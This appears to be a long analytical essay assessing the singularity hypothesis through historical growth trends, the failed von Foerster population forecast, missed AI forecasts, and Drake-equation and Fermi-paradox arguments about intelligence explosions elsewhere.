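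Bostrom used the hardware trend to argue for faster-than-exponential growth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant. If the systems then supply the effort themselves, each doubling comes faster than the last. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

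Thorstad answers that the effort was never constant, because the chip industry had to keep adding researchers. He is right that this undermines Bostrom's use of the trend, though it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Growth over thousands of years

Economists have looked for acceleration in much longer records. Hanson describes history as a series of exponential growth modes, each far faster than the one before. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of about 280 in the first transition and about 60 in the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

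Growth has sped up enormously twice before, so "it has never happened" is a poor argument against another jump. But two cases are a weak basis for predicting a third, and neither involved a machine that improved itself.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rising rate. He found that population growth fit this pattern for most of human history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause.

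In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to about 12,000 years of world economic output. The model predicts infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. Economic growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts, which is a reason to doubt that the old pattern still holds.

The economist William Nordhaus tested whether computing was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. If it were, for example, productivity growth should be rising and capital should be earning a growing share of national income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded in 2021 that an economic singularity was not near. His data predate current AI systems, and an acceleration that began inside a few AI companies might not show up in national statistics until late. The tests are still useful because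 they specify in advance what we should see if a singularity is approaching.

### The population forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the most famous forecast of this kind, and its date has now passed. They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the equation

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people in year t. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, spells out what this implied. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

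The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the predicted window extends to 2032. But the prediction can already be judged, because the world's population diverged from the paper's curve long ago.

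| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The forecast had looked very good, with the equation typically coming within about 7% of historical population estimates. Von Foerster's team calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It also held up for its first three decades. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up was called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday*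 (2026), says the forecast began to fail around 1993.

The equation failed because people began to have fewer children. Von Foerster's team assumed that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population would grow at a higher percentage rate. The mechanism was plausible, but the equation left out how many children parents want. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), people are probably now having too few children to replace themselves, for the first time in history.

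Famine and overcrowding, the limits people worried about at the time, did not stop the growth. This is a problem for anyone who defends a trend by showing that the known obstacles are weak. An AI trend could also end because of something its forecasters left out, such as a change in what developers or governments want.

The forecast also extrapolated further than it seemed to. Von Foerster's team noted that they were extending the record by only 4% in time. But the population had doubled only about five times in the two millennia of data, and the forecast required infinitely many doublings in the last 69 years before its date. Extended backwards, the equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

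The data didn't pin down the date very well either. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests that an asymptote around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The official margin of five and a half years covered the scatter of the data around the best curve, but not the possibility that the curve itself was wrong.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. The doomsday paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much without any worldwide control, although the population is still growing.

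The failure does not refute every model of accelerating growth. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the loop broke because people stopped turning new wealth into more people, and so into more researchers. AI might repair the loop, since companies can spend money on machines that do research. This serious argument depends on what AI can do and how much each machine contributes, and we can't learn either from the historical curve.

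### Forecasts with dates

People have also predicted dates for superintelligence itself. In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the means to create it within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and which later became MIRI, guessed in its early years that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020.

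| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet due |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

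A missed date counts mainly against the person who was confident in it. Suppose a believer gives an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion by some date and a sceptic gives 10%. If the date passes without one, the believer had given that outcome a 20% chance and the sceptic 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic's view by 4.5 to 1. The missed date is very weak evidence against someone who claimed only that an explosion would happen within a thousand years.

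Past failures to predict a one-off event do not show that current forecasts must be wrong, because until the event happens, every forecast whose date has passed will have missed. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, all of which had failed or were still to come. The list would look the same on the day before a correct prediction came true. If 100 people instead of one had predicted the singularity for 2010, its failure to arrive that year would have been no better evidence about when it will happen.

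The record may also exaggerate forecasters' tendency to predict events too early, because a forecast that is too early fails when its date passes, while one that is too late can't fail until the event happens. Someone who said in 1965 that superintelligence would not come before 2200 might be more wrong than Good, but nobody could know it yet.

The misses do show that well-informed people can be wrong by decades. Good and the Singularity Institute both had a plausible account of how self-improvement would work, but it didn't help them predict the date. A forecaster with a similar account today should therefore allow for a wide range of dates unless better evidence narrows it.

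### Who carries the burden of proof

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis deserves a low prior probability because it requires growth to continue at an exponential or faster rate until machines reach superintelligence, and few things grow like that for long. He therefore calls it an extraordinary claim, which needs correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that physics allows such growth, or that nothing rules it out, is not enough.

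Thorstad applies this standard to Bostrom's suggestion that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. He agrees that it might, but points out that Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight exists or is within reach. This is a fair criticism of any argument that moves from "possible" to "likely" without further support.

How much evidence a believer needs depends on the prior and on how confident the conclusion is. The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The table shows the strength needed to reach two levels of confidence.

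| Prior | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 1,881 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 171 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 44 times |

Even with a fairly generous prior, anyone who calls an explosion near-certain therefore needs strong evidence, much more than someone who calls it only a serious possibility.

Thorstad doesn't put a number on his prior, and the reference class problem affects it too. Very few growing quantities keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, which supports a low prior. But among tasks where machines have caught up with people, such as arithmetic and chess, machines soon went far beyond human level, which supports a higher prior. Neither class is obviously the right one for AI research.

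He also claims more than his argument establishes when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Finding faults in the arguments for a claim does not show that the claim is false. A person who puts the chance below 1% is as confident as one who puts it above 99%, and needs equally good reasons. Thorstad's more careful conclusion is only that substantial confidence would be inappropriate at present. Harris, in *Summary*, likewise says he treats the hypothesis as unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges.

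The burden of proof also depends on the speed a believer has in mind. Harris takes the hypothesis to mean that AI becomes many times more intelligent than the smartest human within months or years. Loosemore and Goertzel would also count a rise that took a century. Their version requires far less extraordinary growth, since a thousandfold increase over a century needs only about one doubling a decade.

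## The argument that it has already happened elsewhere

An intelligence explosion has never happened on Earth, so anyone who wants a record of past cases has to look further away. Some writers think the universe must contain one. They argue that with so many planets, many of them far older than ours, other civilisations have almost certainly built machines that went on to surpass them. A singularity would then be an ordinary stage in the history of a technological species, and humans would have no reason to think themselves an exception. The argument has five steps:

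- The universe contains an enormous number of planets where life could start, and many are billions of years older than Earth.
- Life starts on some of them and eventually evolves into a species with advanced technology.
- Some of these species build machines more intelligent than themselves, which then build better ones.
- With so many planets, this has almost certainly happened somewhere already.
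- It will therefore happen on Earth too.

Astronomers have good data on the number of planets, but nobody knows how often life starts or how often a technological species causes an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion in a distant galaxy also would not cause one here, so the conclusion about Earth needs separate support.

### From living beings to machines

The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made the first half of the argument in the 1930s, though he was writing about living beings, not machines. He reasoned that the same matter and forces exist everywhere, so among so many suns, some planets must have inhabitants far more advanced than we are.

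The essay *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001) added machines to the argument. Fermi's paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life is common. The essay argues that biological species soon build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of trillions of times smarter than their makers, which find creatures like us too dull to contact. The republished version has no byline, but its author was probably the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who introduced the word "artilect" as his own. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book draft from the same year, also compares an artilect talking to a human with a human talking to a rock, as the essay does.

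In the book, de Garis calls it "almost certain" that countless civilisations have built artilects, because the laws of physics and chemistry are the same throughout the universe. But uniform laws imply only that similar planets have similar chances of producing life. That chance could be as low as one in 10^30 in every galaxy, which would make life rare throughout the universe.

In 2003, the historian of science Steven Dick gave a reason to expect other species to build such machines. According to his "intelligence principle", improving knowledge and intelligence is what mainly drives cultural evolution, so a society that can increase its intelligence will do so. He concluded that civilisations much older than ours have probably replaced biological minds with artificial ones. Like Vinge's claim about competition, his principle is about what societies want, not whether the self-improvement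 loop would work.

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio take a similar view in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that chemistry limits the size and processing power of organic brains but not of computers. Machines might overtake humans within one or two centuries and then last for billions of years. If other species develop in the same way, they have both technology and organic brains only very briefly, so any aliens we detect are likely to be electronic. Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* suggests that astronomers have therefore been searching in the wrong places and might look near large energy sources, such as black holes, instead of at Earth-like planets.

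Rees and Livio are more careful than de Garis, since they write "if alien intelligence has evolved similarly". They also expect machines to surpass people gradually, which need not involve an intelligence explosion. Marshall Brain sets no such condition in *The Second Intelligent Species* and expects every technological species to follow the same path. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) covers the astronomer Michael Garrett's gloomier proposal that advanced AI may limit how long technological civilisations last. All these writers use expectations about AI on Earth to work out what happens elsewhere.

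### How rare a technological species would have to be

The astronomers Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan worked out the strongest statistical version of the argument. It starts from the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect today. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share of stars with suitable planets, the chances that life, intelligence and detectable technology develop, and the average time a civilisation stays detectable.

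Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, left out that last factor. They counted every technological species that has ever existed in the observable universe, including those that died out:

A = N × f

Here A is the number of technological species, N is the number of planets in habitable zones, where temperatures could allow liquid water, and f is the chance that such a planet ever produces a technological species. Frank and Sullivan assumed 2 × 10^22 stars and one such planet for every five stars, which makes N about 4 × 10^21.

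They then asked how small f would have to be for humans to be the only technological species in cosmic history. They set A at 0.01, so that if the history of the universe ran 100 times, such a species would appear in only one run. Dividing 0.01 by 4 × 10^21 gives f = 2.5 × 10^−24, which they call the "pessimism line". An average of one species in the observable universe would require an f of 2.5 × 10^−22, and an average of one in the Milky Way, which has about 60 billion of these planets, would require an f of one in 60 billion.

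Frank and Sullivan overstate their result when they write that humanity is not the only technological species ever to have existed as long as f is above about 10^−24. Just above the pessimism line, the average number of other species, A, is still only about 0.01, so there is a 99% chance that we are alone. If planets succeed or fail independently, A has to be about 3 for 95% confidence that at least one other succeeds, just as yearly hazard rates have to add up to about 3 for the same confidence. For A to reach 3, f has to be about 7.5 × 10^−22, or 300 times the pessimism line.

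For an intelligence explosion, the calculation needs another factor, the chance that a technological species ever causes one. If that chance is one in 1,000, f has to be 1,000 times higher, or about 7.5 × 10^−19, for 95% confidence that an explosion has happened somewhere. The species doesn't need to have survived, since the claim is only that an explosion has happened. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) extends the method to species that are active now, a stricter condition.

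The real chance could be below these thresholds, small as they are, because a series of unlikely requirements can easily produce a tiny probability. If a technological species requires ten independent developments and each has a chance of one in 200, f is about 10^−23, and the average number of other such species in the observable universe is 0.04.

If someone on each of 10^22 planets shuffled a pack of cards once a second for ten billion years, there would be about 3 × 10^39 shuffles. A pack has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so the chance that any of the shuffles would produce one particular order, chosen in advance, is about one in 10^28. The number of planets is large by everyday standards but small compared with the number of ways to arrange a few dozen objects. Whether the origin of life is anything like shuffling cards is an open question, and the number of planets can't settle it.

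Frank and Sullivan accept that nobody knows f, because there is no theory to guide an estimate and only one known example. They show how pessimistic someone has to be to think we are alone, but not whether that pessimism is wrong.

### When the average is misleading

An example shows what follows from not knowing f. If there are 10^22 planets, each with a 10^−15 chance of producing a technological species, and each such species has a 10^−3 chance of causing an intelligence explosion, then the average number of explosions is 10,000 and the chance of none is negligible. In an earlier paper, *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013), Frank and Sullivan calculated that a chance as low as 10^−15 would still produce at least 1,000 technological species in our region of the universe.

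If the chance of a technological species is 10^−30 instead, the average number of explosions is 10^−11, and there has almost certainly never been one.

Suppose someone thinks these two values are equally likely. The average number of explosions is then halfway between 10,000 and practically zero, or 5,000. There is still a 50% chance that there have been none, because if 10^−30 is the true value, there are almost certainly none anywhere. An average of 5,000 is therefore not overwhelming evidence that at least one has happened. With 1,000 times as many planets, the average would rise to five million and the chance of none would still be 50%.

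People who believe the singularity has already happened elsewhere wrongly treat the planets as independent trials, when they all depend on the same unknown. If chemistry makes the origin of life extremely unlikely, it does so on every planet.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that scientists have made this mistake about alien life for decades. Researchers usually multiply single best guesses for the factors of the Drake equation, as if they knew each factor exactly. Sandberg and his colleagues illustrate the effect with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this implies an average of 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10^−44 chance of none.

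When Sandberg and his colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average was still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounted for much of it. The median works out at only about nine.

They then did the same for the actual Drake equation, once by recombining estimates that other researchers had published for each factor, and once by using ranges that they themselves thought represented current scientific knowledge. The estimates below do not yet take into account that nobody has detected aliens.

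| | Recombined published estimates | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilisations in the Milky Way | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Their own ranges imply that we are more likely than not to be alone in the galaxy, even though they give an average of 27 million civilisations.

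Most of this uncertainty comes from the origin of life. Sandberg and his colleagues set the median at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They defend this wide range partly by comparison with proteins. A medium-sized protein that had to find its folded shape by random search would take far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured ones that do. The first steps towards life came before evolution, so they may have required either a form of self-organisation that nobody has identified or extraordinary luck.

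The 38% depends heavily on this range. By a rough calculation with the same model, a standard deviation of ten orders of magnitude would reduce the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to about 10%, and a standard deviation of five orders to about 1%. A chemist who found a reliable route from simple molecules to life could therefore make the cosmic argument much stronger. Until someone does, a narrow range is hard to defend.

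The model also counts only civilisations that we could detect now, but an intelligence explosion could have happened at any time in the past. Counting all of cosmic history lowers the chance that we are alone by only a few percentage points, because the uncertainty about the origin of life is much larger. On these assumptions, the chance that an intelligence explosion has happened elsewhere is at most about 65%, even if every technological species causes one. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion is impossible, the upper limit falls to about 52%.

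### Why our own existence says little

We know of one planet that has produced a technological species, but this does not show that planets like Earth often do, because of the same observation selection effect that weakened Chalmers's evolutionary argument. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the effect by comparing a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most life-bearing planets with one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet.

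In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared when the Earth was roughly five billion years old, about halfway through the ten billion years for which he expected the Sun to keep shining steadily. He saw no reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as the Sun takes to use up its fuel. If it usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer than a star like the Sun lasts, so most planets run out of time before it evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it does so by luck and tends to appear late in the time available.

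Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", evolutionary changes that intelligence requires but that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of that time. With five hard steps, a planet habitable for twice as long has 2^5, or 32, times the chance. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson co-wrote, compares this to cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations. Hardly any cell gets all of them, but a human body has trillions of cells, so one sometimes does.

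We can infer something about the number of hard steps from the timing, but almost nothing about how hard they are. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with Hanson's example of people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes 100, but successful lock-pickers will have spent about a quarter of an hour on each of these two. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average, because anyone who took longer than an hour is left out of the sample.

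The same effect makes it very hard to estimate how common civilisations are. Suppose intelligence requires three hard steps, on planets that stay habitable for five billion years. If each step takes 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 48,000 completes all three, and Frank and Sullivan's 4 × 10^21 planets would produce about 8 × 10^16 technological species. If each step takes 10^18 years on average, the expected number in the observable universe is less than one in 10,000. On a planet that completes all three, the steps would be spread over its history in much the same way in both cases, so we could not tell from fossils which case describes our universe.

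Carter at first allowed for only one or two hard steps. More recent models suggest that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in one to two billion years, so humans arrived closer to the end of the Earth's habitable period than he thought, which fits a larger number of steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raises the count to five or six. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Hanson that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did. The percentage falls as the number of steps rises, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely.

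Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and the biologist Michael Bonsall made a fuller statistical analysis in 2021. They combined the dates of several major transitions in the history of life with very wide prior estimates of how long each would take. They concluded that the expected time for such transitions probably exceeds the Earth's habitable lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and that intelligent life is therefore probably exceptionally rare.

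All these calculations assume that a hard step could have happened at any time once the earlier ones were complete. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge that assumption. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that produces oxygen
- complex cells with a nucleus
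- animals with many cells
- *Homo sapiens*

The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which is roughly what the hard-steps model predicts. Mills and his colleagues propose that the environment caused the delays, rather than evolution's need for a series of unlikely steps. The early Earth may have been uninhabitable for complex cells, animals and people, and each could evolve only when conditions had changed enough. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet took that long to become suitable for them.

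Supporters of hard steps also point out that each candidate step seems to have happened only once. Eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't be very improbable. But an event may look unique because all the other lineages that achieved it died out. Barrow and Tipler, who proposed uniqueness as a test in 1986, thought that complex traits rarely disappear without leaving traces in a lineage's descendants. Such traces could reveal some of the other occurrences, but a lineage that dies out completely has no descendants to examine.

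Mills and colleagues describe their model as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved the latter. If they are right, technological species could be common on planets whose surfaces change as the Earth's did, which would make it much more likely that at least one other such species has existed. But this would not show how many of those species go on to cause an intelligence explosion.

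### How many observers to expect

Some philosophers think our existence does favour a crowded universe. They accept the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether ten people or 1,000 come into existence, and you find that you are one of them. Under this assumption, it is 100 times as likely that the toss created 1,000 people as that it created ten. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You would then still consider both results equally likely, because somebody exists to ask the question either way.

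If someone starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two universes, the self-indication assumption makes the one where intelligence evolves easily 10^1000 times as likely as the other, which is more than any fossil evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Accepting the assumption would greatly strengthen the cosmic argument, but near-certainty would then depend on an unsettled question in philosophy.

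Shulman and Bostrom mainly wanted to know whether evolution shows that AI is feasible. On the self-sampling assumption, the best evidence comes from intelligence outside our own ancestry, because observers would exist whether or not that intelligence had evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use, as have crows and elephants on other branches. The timing models also suggest at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Evolving complex brains from simple nervous systems therefore doesn't look extraordinarily difficult, although evolving the nervous system itself may have required great luck.

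This helps the case for AI more than the case for aliens. If the hardest step was the origin of life, we could be alone in the observable universe and still find human-level AI fairly easy to build, because engineers don't have to create life first. So proof that we are alone would not show that an intelligence explosion on Earth is unlikely.

### What an explosion elsewhere would mean for Earth

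Suppose the believer is right and there have been 10,000 intelligence explosions in the observable universe. The chance that a given technological species causes one depends on how many such species there have been, and we can't work that out from the number of explosions. The table is based on 10^22 planets.

| Chance of a technological species per planet | Technological species | Explosions | Share of species that cause one |
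|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−18 | 10 thousand | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10^−15 | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10^−9 | 10 trillion | 10,000 | One in a billion |

If humanity is a typical technological species, an intelligence explosion on Earth is certain in the first row and extremely unlikely in the last. A rare event will happen somewhere if it has enough chances, just as someone wins the lottery even though each ticket has a poor chance. Even 10,000 explosions elsewhere would therefore be compatible with almost any forecast for Earth.

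The forecast for Earth depends on the percentage in the last column, which the believer had to assume to calculate the number of explosions. The only basis for choosing that percentage is evidence about AI on Earth, such as the returns to software research, so using the resulting number of explosions to support a forecast for Earth is circular. The believer has even assumed that an explosion is possible, because anyone who gives it a chance above zero has already accepted that.

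An infinite universe would not give us reason to expect an intelligence explosion on Earth. Some cosmological theories hold that the universe is infinite, and if conditions vary enough from place to place, everything with a chance above zero happens somewhere. An intelligence explosion would then be certain to happen somewhere, if it is possible at all. But it would be just as certain that someone somewhere shuffles a pack of cards into perfect order 1,000 times in a row, and that remains extremely unlikely on Earth.

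Finding a machine civilisation would be much better evidence. It would show that machines can take over from the species that built them and, if we could tell that they had improved themselves rapidly, that an intelligence explosion is feasible. It would be weaker evidence of how often explosions happen, because machines that last for billions of years and spread between stars would be far easier to find than species that never built them. If only one technological species in 1,000 caused an explosion, the first ten civilisations we found might still all be machines.

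De Garis did not regard the outcome on Earth as settled, however sure he was about other planets. He thought a mass political movement might try to block artilects, and he expected a terrible war over whether to build them. When he asked his audiences which side they were on, they split roughly evenly.

We also could not use an intelligence explosion elsewhere to predict when one would happen here. A civilisation with a billion-year head start on ours and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion each year would almost certainly have had one by now, if it survived that long. A young civilisation with the same annual chance has only about a 0.01% chance of one in the next century.

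## What the silent sky does and does not show

A civilisation with a billion-year head start would have had time to build superintelligence and send machines across the galaxy. Those machines could have changed planets and stars in ways we could see from Earth, but astronomers have found no sign of such changes. Anyone who thinks intelligence explosions are common has to explain why we see none.

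The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. According to Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, he never published the idea, and Michael Hart formally set out the argument in 1975. The argument depends mainly on the galaxy's age. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, and the galaxy is about a thousand times older than that.

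Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, describes the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads between the stars as a series of steps, including a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals, and tool-users with big brains. Humanity has come that far, and the last step is colonising space. Because nobody seems to have completed the series, Hanson concludes that at least one step is far less likely than it looks. He calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

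If the hard steps are behind us, humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future, but if they are ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails before it spreads. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and most of the hard ones are still ahead.

The last step on his list is an explosion of colonisation rather than intelligence. A superintelligence might never leave its home planet, so the empty sky is evidence against frequent intelligence explosions only if they usually lead to something visible.

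### How far belief should fall

Suppose someone thinks intelligence explosions are equally likely to be common or rare in the part of the universe we can observe. Suppose also that astronomers would have a 5% chance of having found nothing so far if explosions were common and visible, and would certainly have found nothing if they were rare. The person's belief in "common" should then fall from 50% to (0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1), or about 5%.

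Now suppose there is a 50% chance that explosions, if common, would leave nothing for us to notice. The chance of an empty sky if explosions are common rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, so the probability that they are common falls only to about 34%.

| Chance that common explosions would be quiet | Belief in "common" after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 34% |
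| 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% |

The 5% chance of missing visible explosions matters much less than the chance that explosions are quiet. Reducing the 5% to zero would only lower the 34% in the third row to 33%. The result depends mostly on how superintelligences behave, which astronomers have never measured.

The calculation assumes that all superintelligences share the same tendency to stay quiet. If each one decides independently, quietness does little to explain the silent sky. Suppose 1,000 of them are close enough to see and each has a 99% chance of staying quiet. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, arguing that if there were a million alien civilisations, we would notice if just one had transformed a large enough region of space.

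Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much different kinds of silence should change their estimates of the chance that we are alone. Radio searches could detect a civilisation as noisy as ours only within about 59 light years. Surveys for waste heat reach much further, because a galaxy full of machines running on starlight should glow in the infrared. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

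| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation found in the infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

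The radio searches hardly change the estimates. The last row changes them a lot, but only because its model assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy if they last. The infrared row also depends on guesses about behaviour: a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one.

### Rare technological species

The sky may be empty because technological species are extremely rare, which many estimates of their number allow. This explanation doesn't require aliens to agree on anything, because if life hardly ever starts, it fails to start on each planet independently.

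Silence should also change the most uncertain estimates most. In calculations by Sandberg and his colleagues, it lowers the median estimate of how often life starts by a factor of between 7 and about 10^37, but it lowers the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by little more than a factor of two. They conclude that the sky gives us only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

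The objection is that nobody has independent evidence that any past step is hard enough. Hanson notes that biologists have plausible, if sketchy, explanations for each step. If researchers could narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, the conclusion of Sandberg's team could change, and short lifetimes for civilizations would become a more serious explanation for the silence.

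Rare species would undermine the claim that an intelligence explosion has already happened elsewhere, but not the case for one on Earth.

### Machines that stay quiet

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilisations turn inward, moving into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they end up in something like a black hole. He compares this to the development of an embryo, in which some outcomes are nearly fixed in advance, and expects civilisations that stay in ordinary space to be very rare failures. The idea is testable because each civilisation's radio leakage should reliably stop when it reaches its own singularity, but astronomers have not yet detected any such leakage.

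Hanson had already objected in 1998 that even beings who care only about virtual worlds would want more matter and energy to run them, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster. If their energy use grew by only 0.01% a year, it would increase by a factor of about 10^43 in a million years. The Milky Way has only about 10^11 stars, so they would have to either stop growing or look elsewhere.

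*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, so the absence of visible aliens may rule out only those that kept growing. But even slow growth is enough to fill a galaxy in a small part of the galaxy's lifetime, and Hanson expects a few colonists to leave even if most of their society stays at home. A superintelligence that controlled its whole civilisation could stop them from leaving, but to explain the silence, every such superintelligence would have to do this for billions of years.

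Fear is another possible reason for silence. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species may keep quiet for fear of being eliminated. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, applies game theory to the "dark forest", an idea from Liu Cixin's novel of that name. A civilisation can't be sure what another one intends or how fast its technology will advance, so in Naudé's simple games its best strategy is to hide, and to destroy any other that it hears broadcasting.

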